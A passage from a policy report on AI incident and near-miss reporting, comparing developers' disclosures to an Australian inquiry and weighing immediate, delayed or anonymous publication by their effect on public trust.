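The companies' real disclosures are no easier to compare. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data. Anthropic had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised activity on Australian government systems. The difference might reflect the companies' agents, how much data each company searched, or what each counts as an incident. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting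 Beyond Frontier Models* that transparency will be unreliable until standards exist for reporting and analysing AI incidents.

### Every event, later, or only in total

An authority that receives near-miss reports could publish each one immediately, publish them after a delay, or release only anonymous annual totals. The likely effects in the table are inferred, since nobody has tested them for AI.

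| What the public sees | Trust in the company | Trust in the regulator | Trust in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every event at once, with names | Candid companies look worse unless their rivals must publish too | Outsiders can check how it responded | May fall as minor events accumulate |
| Named reports after a fixed delay | Readers learn of the repair along with the fault | Depends on what it did in the meantime | Less alarm over faults that are already fixed |
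| Anonymous yearly totals | Little change, because nobody knows whose events they were | Hard to judge | All developers share the blame |

Immediate publication does most to prevent concealment, but the first account of an incident is often wrong, and attackers may still be able to exploit the fault. A delay allows time for repairs, but someone else may disclose the incident first, as Anthropic found in Philadelphia. A fixed publication date, with earlier notice to the victim, would at least stop a developer from waiting for a convenient moment.

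Anonymous incident totals protect secrets best, but they may be unfair to careful companies. Trent (2026), in *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers*, argues that most people treat AI as a single category, so one company's failure damages trust in every AI company. He offers no experiment to support this. If he is right, anonymous totals make the problem worse, because readers can't tell the company that caused most of the incidents from one that caused none.

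Confidentiality can also reduce trust in the regulator. If people learn years later that the regulator had warnings about a system before it hurt someone, they may blame the regulator as well as the developer. Writing about a proposed Australian register of near misses, Tsipursky warns that a register that "reveals nothing meaningful" would become a public relations exercise. He proposes giving regulators the full confidential report and publishing a standard summary of what failed, how someone noticed, what prevented greater harm and what the organisation changed. He would also include whether the system was still in use and whether the same failure had happened again.

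NASA's database of pilots' reports leaves out names but still describes what happened. Anonymity is harder to keep among frontier developers because there are so few of them. For near misses, the authority could instead publish each developer's totals by name, with the number of runs the developer checked and how it chose them. Publishing those details would reveal some commercial information, but without them the developer that searched most thoroughly for near misses would seem to have the worst agents.
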